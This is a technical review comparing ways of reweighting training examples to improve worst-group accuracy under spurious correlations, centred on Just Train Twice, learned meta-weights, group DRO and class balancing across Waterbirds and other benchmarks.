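# Upweighting a first model's hard examples versus learning the weights: effects on generalisation

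## Example weights, margins and worst-group accuracy

Example weighting means training a classifier with some training examples counting for more than others. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), counts them all equally. It adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training set, where the loss on an example grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. Classifiers trained this way often do well on average but badly on unusual cases. One common remedy is to train a model once, find the examples it got wrong or nearly wrong, and train again with those examples counting for more.

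Researchers disagree about how well it works to upweight examples that were hard for a first model. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes upweighting the first model's errors to help small groups. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) found that upweighting examples by how narrowly a first model got them right or wrong was insufficient. They had better results with weights that an optimiser learned against held-out data.

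### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to test whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

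A group here is a combination of label and background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the sizes of all four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same training counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
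| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Such a failure barely lowers average accuracy but is obvious in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues applied ordinary training to a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy. They computed the average with each group weighted by its share of the training set, so a 40% error rate on waterbirds on land would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

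Weights enter through the training loss. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i under parameters θ. Ordinary training minimises the plain average of the ℓᵢ, and weighted training minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect on this sum as putting three copies of it in the dataset. Someone who knows the groups can weight examples in inverse proportion to group size, so that each group has the same total weight. One waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues did the equivalent by drawing training images from each group with equal probability. With regularisation strength and training length tuned for both methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs,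 the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. It seems to have emphasised the rare group too much, at the expense of the others.

Upweighting the right examples can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, but even correct group labels don't guarantee this. Two-round methods try to get the same benefit without group labels by upweighting the first model's mistakes as a proxy for examples from rare groups.

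### Loss and margin as measures of hardness

The loss is one measure of how hard an example is for a given model. Another is the margin:

margin = (probability of the correct class) − (highest probability of any other class).

The margin runs from −1 to +1. A negative margin means the model's prediction is wrong, and a margin near zero means the example lies close to the boundary between two classes. Loss and margin always put examples in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can order them differently when there are three or more. For example, if a model gives the correct class 0.40 and two others 0.30 each, the margin is +0.10 and the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.40) is 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.55, the margin is −0.10, which is worse, but the loss is 0.80, which is better.

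Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, proposed the margin as a basis for weights. Their setting was adversarial training, in which the training inputs carry small perturbations chosen to fool the model. They gave small weights to examples with large positive margins, larger ones to examples near the boundary, and the largest to examples on the wrong side. The formula is a smooth step,

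w = sigmoid(−γ(margin − β)),

where β sets the margin at which the step falls and γ sets how sharp it is; the weights are then rescaled to average one. Wang and colleagues recomputed the margins as training went on, after an initial period with equal weights, because a barely trained model's margins carry little information. The methods at issue here mostly take them from a finished first-round model instead and then leave the weights fixed.

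That makes the first round's length important. Sagawa and colleagues trained their standard Waterbirds model for 300 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end it classified every training image correctly, so its error set would be empty. When they stopped the same network after one epoch on the same data, its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 7.1%, so its error set would include nearly all of that group. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with their own use of first-round margins: an overtrained classifier can be confident where it should not be, and the margin measures how hard an example is for the first model, not for the one about to be trained.

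### Rare groups and new sources

"More robust" can mean two different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the other. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, distinguishes between subpopulation shift and domain generalisation. In subpopulation shift, every kind of test data also occurs in training but in different proportions, and the usual measure is accuracy on the kind where the model does worst. Waterbirds is an example. In domain generalisation, the test data come from sources absent from training, and the usual measure is average performance on them. For example, a tumour-detection dataset in *WILDS* has tissue slides from five hospitals, and the model trains on some of the hospitals and is tested on another. Some problems combine both, such as a satellite-image dataset that tests on later years than the training data cover and also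 measures performance separately for each region of the world.

The distinction matters for weighting because weighting can turn one mixture of the training sources into any other mixture of them. In principle, it can therefore undo the imbalance in Waterbirds, but it cannot supply slides from a hospital that contributed none. If weighting helps on slides from such a hospital, it must do so less directly, such as by making the model rely less on features peculiar to the training hospitals.

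### Three examples under a fixed rule

A classifier with two features is enough to show how a fixed rule can go wrong. The core feature is the bird's shape, +1 if it looks like a landbird and −1 if it looks like a waterbird. The spurious feature is the background, +1 for land and −1 for water. The label is +1 for landbird. The first-round model computes

score = 0.5 × shape + 1.5 × background

and predicts "landbird" when the score is positive, so it leans on the background three times as heavily as on the bird. Its loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−label × score)).

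| Example | Features | Label | Probability of the label | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: landbird on land | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.88 | +0.76 | 0.13 |
| B: landbird on water | (1, −1) | +1 | 0.27 | −0.46 | 1.31 |
| C: landbird on land, labelled waterbird | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 2.13 |

B should get more weight, but C is a realistic labelling error. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels, and Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) report in *MaskTune* that some of its landbirds are labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. An image like C is a problem even with group labels, because its recorded label and background place it among the 56 waterbirds on land.

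Weights proportional to loss give C about 60% of the total, B 37% and A 4%. Weighting by margin does no better. With γ = 5 and β = 0, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives weights before rescaling of 0.98 for C, 0.91 for B and 0.02 for A. Adjusting γ and β can narrow the gap between C and B but cannot reverse it, because any rule that gives more weight to a lower margin must put C first. A rule that gives more weight to low-loss examples puts A first, so no rule that only rises or only falls with the loss can put B first.

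Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that researchers who worried about wrong labels preferred examples with small losses, which are more likely to be clean, while those who worried about rare classes preferred examples with large losses, which are more likely to be rare. Neither policy works on a dataset with both problems. Ren and colleagues argued that the weighting problem is ill-defined until someone specifies what unbiased data would look like.

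### Learning the weights against a target set

Their solution was to specify it with a small set of trusted examples. Many papers call this the validation set or meta set; "target set" is clearer, because a validation set in the usual sense only helps to choose settings such as training length. The weights become the solution of a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on the weighted training data:

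θ\*(w) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

The outer level picks the weights whose trained model does best on the M target examples, which all count equally:

w\* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises (1/M) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ\*(w)), with j running over the target set.

Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues replaced it with a one-step rule that runs inside ordinary batch-by-batch training:

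1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of target examples, and set every training weight to zero.
2. Work out where a single trial step on the weighted training loss would move the parameters, as a function of the weights.
3. Differentiate the target loss after that trial step with respect to each weight. This shows which weights, if raised slightly, would lower the target loss.
4. Set negative results to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and take the real training step with those weights.

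The derivative in step 3 has a simple form. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Up to a constant factor, the weight of example i before clipping is the dot product

(gradient of the target loss) · (gradient of ℓᵢ).

An example gains weight when its gradient points the same way as the target set's, because a step that lowers its loss also lowers the target loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the weight is zero. Ren and colleagues estimate that training this way takes about three times as long as regular training.

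In the toy case the gradients, with the shape parameter first, are (−0.12, −0.12) for A, (−0.73, +0.73) for B and (+0.88, +0.88) for C. Suppose the target set has one A-type and one B-type example, both correctly labelled. Its average gradient is (−0.43, +0.31), and the dot products of this average with the three gradients are about +0.01 for A, +0.53 for B and −0.10 for C. After clipping and rescaling, B has 97% of the weight, A 3% and C none.

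Before training, the average loss on the target set is 0.72. A single training step of size one with the learned weights lowers it to 0.31, raises the shape parameter from 0.5 to 1.2, and halves the background parameter from 1.6 to 0.8, which puts B on the correct side of the boundary. The same step gives a target loss of 0.59 with equal weights and 0.64 with weights proportional to loss. Weighting by loss does slightly worse than equal weighting because the mislabelled example pulls down the shape parameter along with the background parameter.

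*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* reports similar results for real networks on a small problem. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s using 5,000 images, most of them 9s. The target set was 10 images taken from the training data, balanced between the two digits. With 200 nines for each four, the error rate rose by only about 2%, far less than with resampling or with a rule that kept the highest-loss images from the majority class.

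In their label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), learned weights gave 86.7% accuracy and ordinary training 59.5% when 40% of the labels were flipped to a single class and the target set had 10 clean images per class. But ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images, reached 85.2%, so most of the gain came from having clean images. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, random weights reached 86.1% and learned weights 86.9%, which suggests that some of the benefit of reweighting can be regularisation.

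In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analysed a close variant of the one-step rule for very wide networks, assuming that gradients are similar for examples of the same class and opposed for examples of different classes. They proved that the weights of wrongly labelled examples fall to zero and stay there while the model fits the target set. Once the target loss is small, this filtering is no longer guaranteed, because the gradient of the target examples is close to zero and so is its dot product with any other gradient. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the weights of the mislabelled images rose slightly above zero late in training.

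The approach is still in use, now mostly on language models. *MetaOPD* (2026) follows the same sequence of trial step, weight update and real step to weight individual tokens when one language model learns from another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates the target loss through the training run rather than through one trial step. It computes each weight from a fixed numerical description of the example, because separate weights for every training example would be too many to fit well and would not apply to data that arrive later. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) likewise trains a network that can score examples it was not trained on. Jain and colleagues had already used a network to compute weights from the image alone. In the toy case, such a network would have to give A and C the same weight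 because their features are identical.

### What the target set contains

These results depend on the target examples. If the only target example is the A-type one, the dot products become +0.03 for A, exactly 0 for B and −0.21 for C. The rule still discards the mislabelled image, but it now gives the minority case no weight, which is less than ordinary training would give it. The optimisation still finds good weights, but for data without landbirds on water.

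Intermediate cases are more relevant in practice. In a training batch of 95 A-type and 5 B-type images, roughly the balance in Waterbirds, ordinary training gives the B-type images 5% of the total weight. Learned weights give them about 9% if the target set has the same 95-to-5 mix, as a random sample of the training data would, and 66% if half of the target set is B-type. The model, batch and learning rule are identical in both cases, so the target set accounts for the whole difference.

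Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. The validation set therefore holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. LaBonte and colleagues warn that a method that trains on the validation set can improve worst-group accuracy without doing anything else to balance the groups. So when learned weights that use the validation set as a target beat fixed weights that do not use it, the extra waterbirds on land may explain part of the gain. Jain and colleagues optimised the choice of target set itself, comparing easy, random and hard ones.

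## Just Train Twice: upweighting a first model's errors on four datasets

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the simplest two-round method, and its published results are the strongest evidence for fixed weights. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues set it out in four steps:

1. Train a first-round model by ordinary training for T epochs, few enough that it cannot fit the whole training set.
2. Run this model on the training set and collect the error set, meaning every example it misclassifies.
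3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set by ordinary training, and keep that one.

In the weighted loss, wᵢ is λ for examples with a negative margin and 1 for the rest, so narrow and confident mistakes get the same weight. The method adds two settings to ordinary training, T and λ, and is equivalent to ordinary training when λ = 1.

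JTT needs no group labels on the training data, but it does need them on the validation set, because Liu and colleagues chose T, λ, the learning rate and the regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on that set.

### The datasets

*Just Train Twice* tests JTT on Waterbirds and three larger datasets. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) re-ran the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* and give the group counts for all four datasets.

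CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.

The MultiNLI training set has 206,175 sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The spurious feature is a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs that have such a word and 30% of those that don't.

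CivilComments has about 269,000 training comments from online forums, 11% of them toxic. The spurious features are mentions of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Each identity gives one toxic and one non-toxic group, and the 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

The image models were ResNet-50s, and the text models were versions of BERT, a pretrained language model.

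### Group DRO, CVaR and Learning from Failure

Besides ordinary training, the comparison included three other methods. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), with i running over the n_g examples of group g.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups whose loss is currently high, and trains the model on the weighted loss. This requires a group label for every training example, so Liu and colleagues treated group DRO as an upper reference point. The weights change during training, and fixed weights cannot always replace them. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, a group DRO solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting. They also gave a non-convex counterexample in which no fixed weighting leads to the group DRO solution, and the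 losses of neural networks are non-convex.

CVaR training does not use group labels. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If α is close to the smallest group's share of the data, a low value of that average roughly guarantees a low loss for every group, whatever the groups are. The set of highest-loss examples changes as the model changes, so the algorithm recomputes it at every step.

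Learning from Failure comes from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. It trains two networks side by side and deliberately handicaps the first. Where p is the probability of the correct label, the first network's loss is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual pull, and one with probability 0.1 keeps 32%. The first network therefore concentrates on easy examples and comes to depend on the spurious feature. The second network trains on the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

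(first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

An example that only the first network finds hard gets a weight near 1.

Learning from Failure needed the handicap on its first network. On handwritten digits where 99% of the training images had a colour that matched the digit, ordinary training reached 50.3% accuracy on a test set without that link, and Learning from Failure reached 74.0%. When Nam and colleagues gave the first network the ordinary loss instead, Learning from Failure's accuracy fell to 49.9%. They attribute this to an ordinary network learning something about the digits as well as the colours, which makes its failures a poorer guide. JTT's first model also uses the ordinary loss, but it stops early and, on the image datasets, trains under strong regularisation. These restrictions seem to serve the same purpose as the handicap.

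### Worst-group accuracy and its cost

Liu and colleagues report the following test results. Worst-group accuracy comes first, with average accuracy in brackets, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
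| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

JTT has the best worst-group accuracy on every dataset among the methods that don't use group labels in training. It gains 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training on average and loses 4.2 points of average accuracy. The cost is highest on CelebA, at 7.6 points, where group DRO gives up only 2.7 for a better worst-group score. (MAPLE, a later method that learns a weight for every example, has higher scores than JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA.)

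According to the paper, JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but the figure varies widely by dataset: 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is flattering to JTT because group DRO was at a disadvantage there. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so it trained on four coarser ones (toxic or not, any identity mentioned or none), while the test used all 16. Its scores there also lack the adjustment for small groups that was used on the other three datasets.

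### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the training set's group labels, which JTT does not use, to check which examples it had upweighted. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it.

The size of the error set can be calculated from those two figures. The training data has 56 waterbirds on land, so 49 were in the error set, and since they made up 19.1% of it, the whole set had about 257 images. The paper also reports how common each group was in the error set relative to the training data: 15.92 times as common for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. The other counts follow from these ratios, up to rounding. The last column applies the λ of 100 selected on the validation set.

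| Group | In the error set | Share of training set | Share of weight at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 of 56 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 69 of 184 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 136 of 1,057 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 4 of 3,498 | 73.0% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. The first model relied on the background but also tended to predict "landbird", the label of 77% of the training images, so it misclassified 17% of all waterbirds and only 2% of landbirds.

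Upweighting the first model's errors produces weights close to what the task needs, even though those errors seem to identify rare groups poorly. In the original training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, against 1.6% of those with a land background. After weighting, the figures are 67% and 56%. The background is now a very weak predictor of the label, so a model that relied on it would do badly on the weighted data.

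The same arithmetic on the other datasets shows JTT doing rather different things under one name.

On CivilComments the error set was almost exactly the toxic class. Toxic comments that mention one of the identities were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, close to the maximum of about 8.8 that is possible when 11.3% of all comments are toxic. Non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the training data. So the first model had classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, and JTT with its λ of 6 amounted to counting toxic comments six times. This gave them about 42% of the total weight, close to an even split between the two classes. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

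The same thing happened on CelebA, but to a lesser degree. The error set had about 14,000 faces, of which roughly three-quarters were blond women and 9% were blond men. With λ at 50, blond people's share of the weight rose from 15% to around 70%.

On MultiNLI, where JTT gained least, upweighting gave the worst group little extra weight. This group, the neutral pairs with a negation word, made up 1.0% of the training set. The first model got about 30% of all training pairs wrong, so the error set held some 60,000 pairs, and only 2.2% of them came from the worst group. Multiplying the weight of every pair in the error set by 6 raises the group's share of the total weight from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

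### Whether the particular examples matter

Two tests on Waterbirds separate the effect of the error set's mix of groups from the effect of its individual images. In the first, Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy went from 86.7% to 86.0%. In the second, they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

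The swap suggests that using the specific images the first model got wrong adds almost nothing once the group counts are right. But it is a weak test for waterbirds on land, the group that matters most, because the error set already had 49 of the 56 images in that group, and any other selection of 49 would include at least 42 of the same ones. The evidence is better for landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, because most of the images in each group were outside the error set.

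The fall in the removal test makes sense given the weights. If λ stayed at 100, removing the extra copies of waterbirds on water leaves waterbirds with only 13% of the weight on water backgrounds, compared with 56% on land backgrounds. The background then predicts the label again, but with waterbirds now associated with land instead of water.

Another experiment, in the paper's appendix, appears to contradict the swap test. Just Train Twice sorted the images into only two pools, by whether the background matches the bird, and replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same pool. Performance dropped clearly. The paper takes this as a sign that the particular images with matching backgrounds are important, but allows that a change in label balance could be the reason. Label balance probably is the reason, because about 77% of the images with matching backgrounds are landbirds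 on land, so drawing at random from that pool replaces most of the 136 waterbirds on water with landbirds. That alone would cut the waterbirds' share of the weight from 64% to about 30%.

Just Train Twice also tests upweighting all the images that contradict the spurious feature, using the true group labels to find them. This did worse than JTT, with worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. The rule ignores which label is rare, so on CelebA it upweights non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset with 71,629 images.

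Later work has mostly tried to get a cleaner error set. In the first round, *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) adds an adjustable term for each training example to the network's output. Training can then fit hard examples through these terms instead of through the network. The terms are dropped before the errors are collected, and the network, having learned less from the hard examples, should misclassify more of them.

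It is less certain how clean the set has to be. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes another way to detect minority examples on Waterbirds. The method flagged about twice as many images as there are in the minority groups, yet rebalancing on them still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper attributes this to missed minority examples doing more harm than majority examples upweighted by mistake. This is one run on one dataset, but it is consistent with JTT's results at 19.1% precision. In the removal test, some of the apparent false alarms were themselves useful.

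### Choosing T and λ

The error set depends on when the first round stops. Liu and colleagues varied the length of that round, T, from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

Two results give reason to expect such a window. Nam and colleagues found that during training, the loss on examples that fit the spurious feature quickly falls towards zero, while the loss on the others rises at first and falls only later. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved that a network's outputs early in training can separate examples by their spurious features. If the first model is trained for much too long, it starts to memorise the exceptions, and they drop out of the error set.

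The window differs between datasets. Tuning on the validation set gave T = 60 for Waterbirds, 1 for CelebA and 2 for each of the text datasets, with λ = 100, 50 and 6 respectively. Finding these values requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training did better than this (72.6% and 47.2%) when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. CVaR and Learning from Failure also lost accuracy, and Learning from Failure fell furthest, to 44.1% and 24.4%. Choosing by average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, and reweighting has little effect on large networks under those conditions.

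JTT may need few labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9%, and with a twentieth it reached 76.0%. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth (993 images). But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so a tenth of it has about 13 waterbirds on land, while 119 images drawn at random from the training set would have one or two.

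Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, criticise the original evaluations of both JTT and group DRO for using validation sets with plenty of minority examples, which make tuning easier than it would be in practice. They tested group DRO and several other methods, but not JTT, with validation data as skewed as the training data, and found that with so few minority examples the choice of settings became unreliable.

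JTT's performance also depends on which groups the validation set distinguishes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, ran JTT on chest X-rays where the presence of a pacemaker was spuriously linked to the diagnosis. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Ordinary training scored 0.740 on test data without the link. JTT scored 0.791 when they tuned it on groups defined by diagnosis and pacemaker, but 0.682 when they split those groups further by sex. With no validation groups, JTT was no better than ordinary training on three of their four datasets.

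### Fixed and recomputed error sets

JTT and CVaR both upweight high-loss examples, but JTT did better on all four datasets. On Waterbirds, CVaR gained 3.3 points of worst-group accuracy over ordinary training and JTT gained 14.1.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to JTT computing its set once, while CVaR keeps changing it. At some points in training, CVaR upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT upweighted nearly 90% throughout. On CelebA, the best α was so small that CVaR upweighted only 13% of the blond men, compared with 95% for JTT.

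To test the explanation, they changed JTT so that it recomputed the error set from the second model's mistakes every K epochs. They started from a first model trained for 50 epochs and retuned all settings for each K.

| Error set on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Recomputed every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Recomputed every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
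| Recomputed every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Fixed (main experiment, T = 60) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Just Train Twice concludes that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, at least on Waterbirds. The table supports a narrower claim, because recomputing the set every 10 or 20 epochs badly hurt the worst-group score, but every 30 epochs made no difference and every 50 (K = 50) gave the best score. That 1.9-point lead over the fixed set is not strong evidence for recomputing, since Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of similar worst-group scores on Waterbirds at between 1 and 2 points, and the fixed result comes from a first model with a different T. Training could also stop early, so the best model with K = 50 may have been trained with anywhere from zero to five updates of the set.

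### The same four datasets with more tuning

The size of JTT's advantage also depends on how well ordinary training does. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and selected among them by worst-group validation accuracy. Their class-balancing method samples each label equally often and uses neither group labels nor a first-round model.

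| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class balancing | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

In the later study, JTT scores 1 point lower on Waterbirds and 5.5 points lower on CelebA than in the original paper. Ordinary training scores 13 and 32 points higher than in the original, which removes JTT's advantage. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and regularisation strength on each image dataset, and the pairs that worked best for ordinary training in the later study were not among them. The later study's chosen batch size on Waterbirds was also 4 images, compared with 64 in the original.

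The re-run may be slightly unfair to JTT, because it allowed 50 draws for each method, and JTT had six settings to search while ordinary training had four. JTT's CelebA score was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over the five runs. Even so, JTT's only remaining clear gain over ordinary training is on CivilComments, where the error set was almost identical to the toxic class. Class balancing does as well there and takes about half the training time per epoch.

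## The same method on twelve datasets without group labels

Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings using group labels on the validation set, which are unavailable in many applications. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and one of its comparisons used no group labels at all. In that comparison, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT and 63.6% for class reweighting, which gives every class the same total weight and needs no first-round model.

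### Datasets and methods

The benchmark includes Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The other eight datasets are:

- MetaShift: photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.
- ImageNetBG: nine kinds of object, with unfamiliar backgrounds in the test images.
- NICO++: 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass or water.
- Living17: 17 classes of living things, with different subtypes in training and testing.
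- MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert: chest X-rays from two hospitals, to be classified as normal or abnormal, with groups based on race and sex.
- CXRMultisite: a mixture of those two collections, in which 90% of pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of healthy patients from the other.
- MIMICNotes: clinical notes, used to predict whether a patient will die, with groups based on gender.

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on the validation set, and reran it with three random seeds. In total they trained more than 10,000 models. Most were ResNet-50s for images or BERT models for text.

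Three of the 20 methods could not run without group labels. Methods that work on groups treated each class as a group, so group DRO minimised the loss on the worst class.

| Method | How examples count | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | More if a handicapped network finds them hard | 52.9% |
| CVaR | Only those with the highest current loss | 57.8% |
| Focal loss | More if the current model finds them hard | 57.9% |
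| Ordinary training | Equally | 59.9% |
| JTT | λ times if the first-round model got them wrong | 60.1% |
| Class reweighting | In inverse proportion to class size | 63.6% |
| Class resampling | Each class drawn equally often | 64.3% |
| Group DRO on classes | More if their class has a high loss | 64.5% |
| Retraining the final classifier (three methods) | Classes balanced in the second stage | 65.4–66.2% |

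Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gives the correct label a higher probability p:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p.

With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, and one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%. The factor depends on the current model's predictions, so the weights change throughout training.

The three methods that recompute hardness during training all did worse than ordinary training on average. JTT, which computes it once, did about as well as ordinary training. The methods that balance classes did better than any of these, although they don't use the hardness of individual examples.

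### Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy

Without group labels, Yang and colleagues chose settings by worst-class accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any class. Computing this requires only class labels. If 90% of the examples share one label, a model that always predicts that label has 90% average accuracy but 0% worst-class accuracy.

To test the rule, they used it to choose a stopping point for each of many training runs, then compared the worst-group test accuracy there with the best that any stopping point in the run achieved. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy fell short of the best by an average of 2.4 percentage points over the 12 datasets, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy fell short by 10.2 points. On CheXpert, the shortfalls were 0.4 and 30.9 points, respectively.

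Idrissi and colleagues had already found that choosing settings by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy. Over their four datasets, the drop was 15.6 points for ordinary training, 19.7 for JTT and 13.1 for class resampling. JTT therefore went from slightly above ordinary training to 3.5 points below it.

Worst-class accuracy can still be high when a model does poorly on a small group within a class. On CelebA, men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in the training set. If the validation data have the same mix, a model that correctly classifies 95% of blond women and 45% of blond men has 92% accuracy on the blond class. The stopping rule lost 5.0 points on CelebA, more than on most of the other datasets.

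The rule has not replaced group labels in published comparisons. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that methods designed to work without group labels still use them to select the final model.

### Results by dataset

JTT's average hides large gains and losses on individual datasets. The table sorts the datasets by class imbalance, which is the share of the most common class minus that of the rarest, in percentage points. The other columns give worst-group accuracy in per cent.

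| Dataset | Class imbalance | Ordinary training | JTT | Class reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | 50.1 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| CheXpert | 80 | 41.7 | 60.4 | 73.7 |
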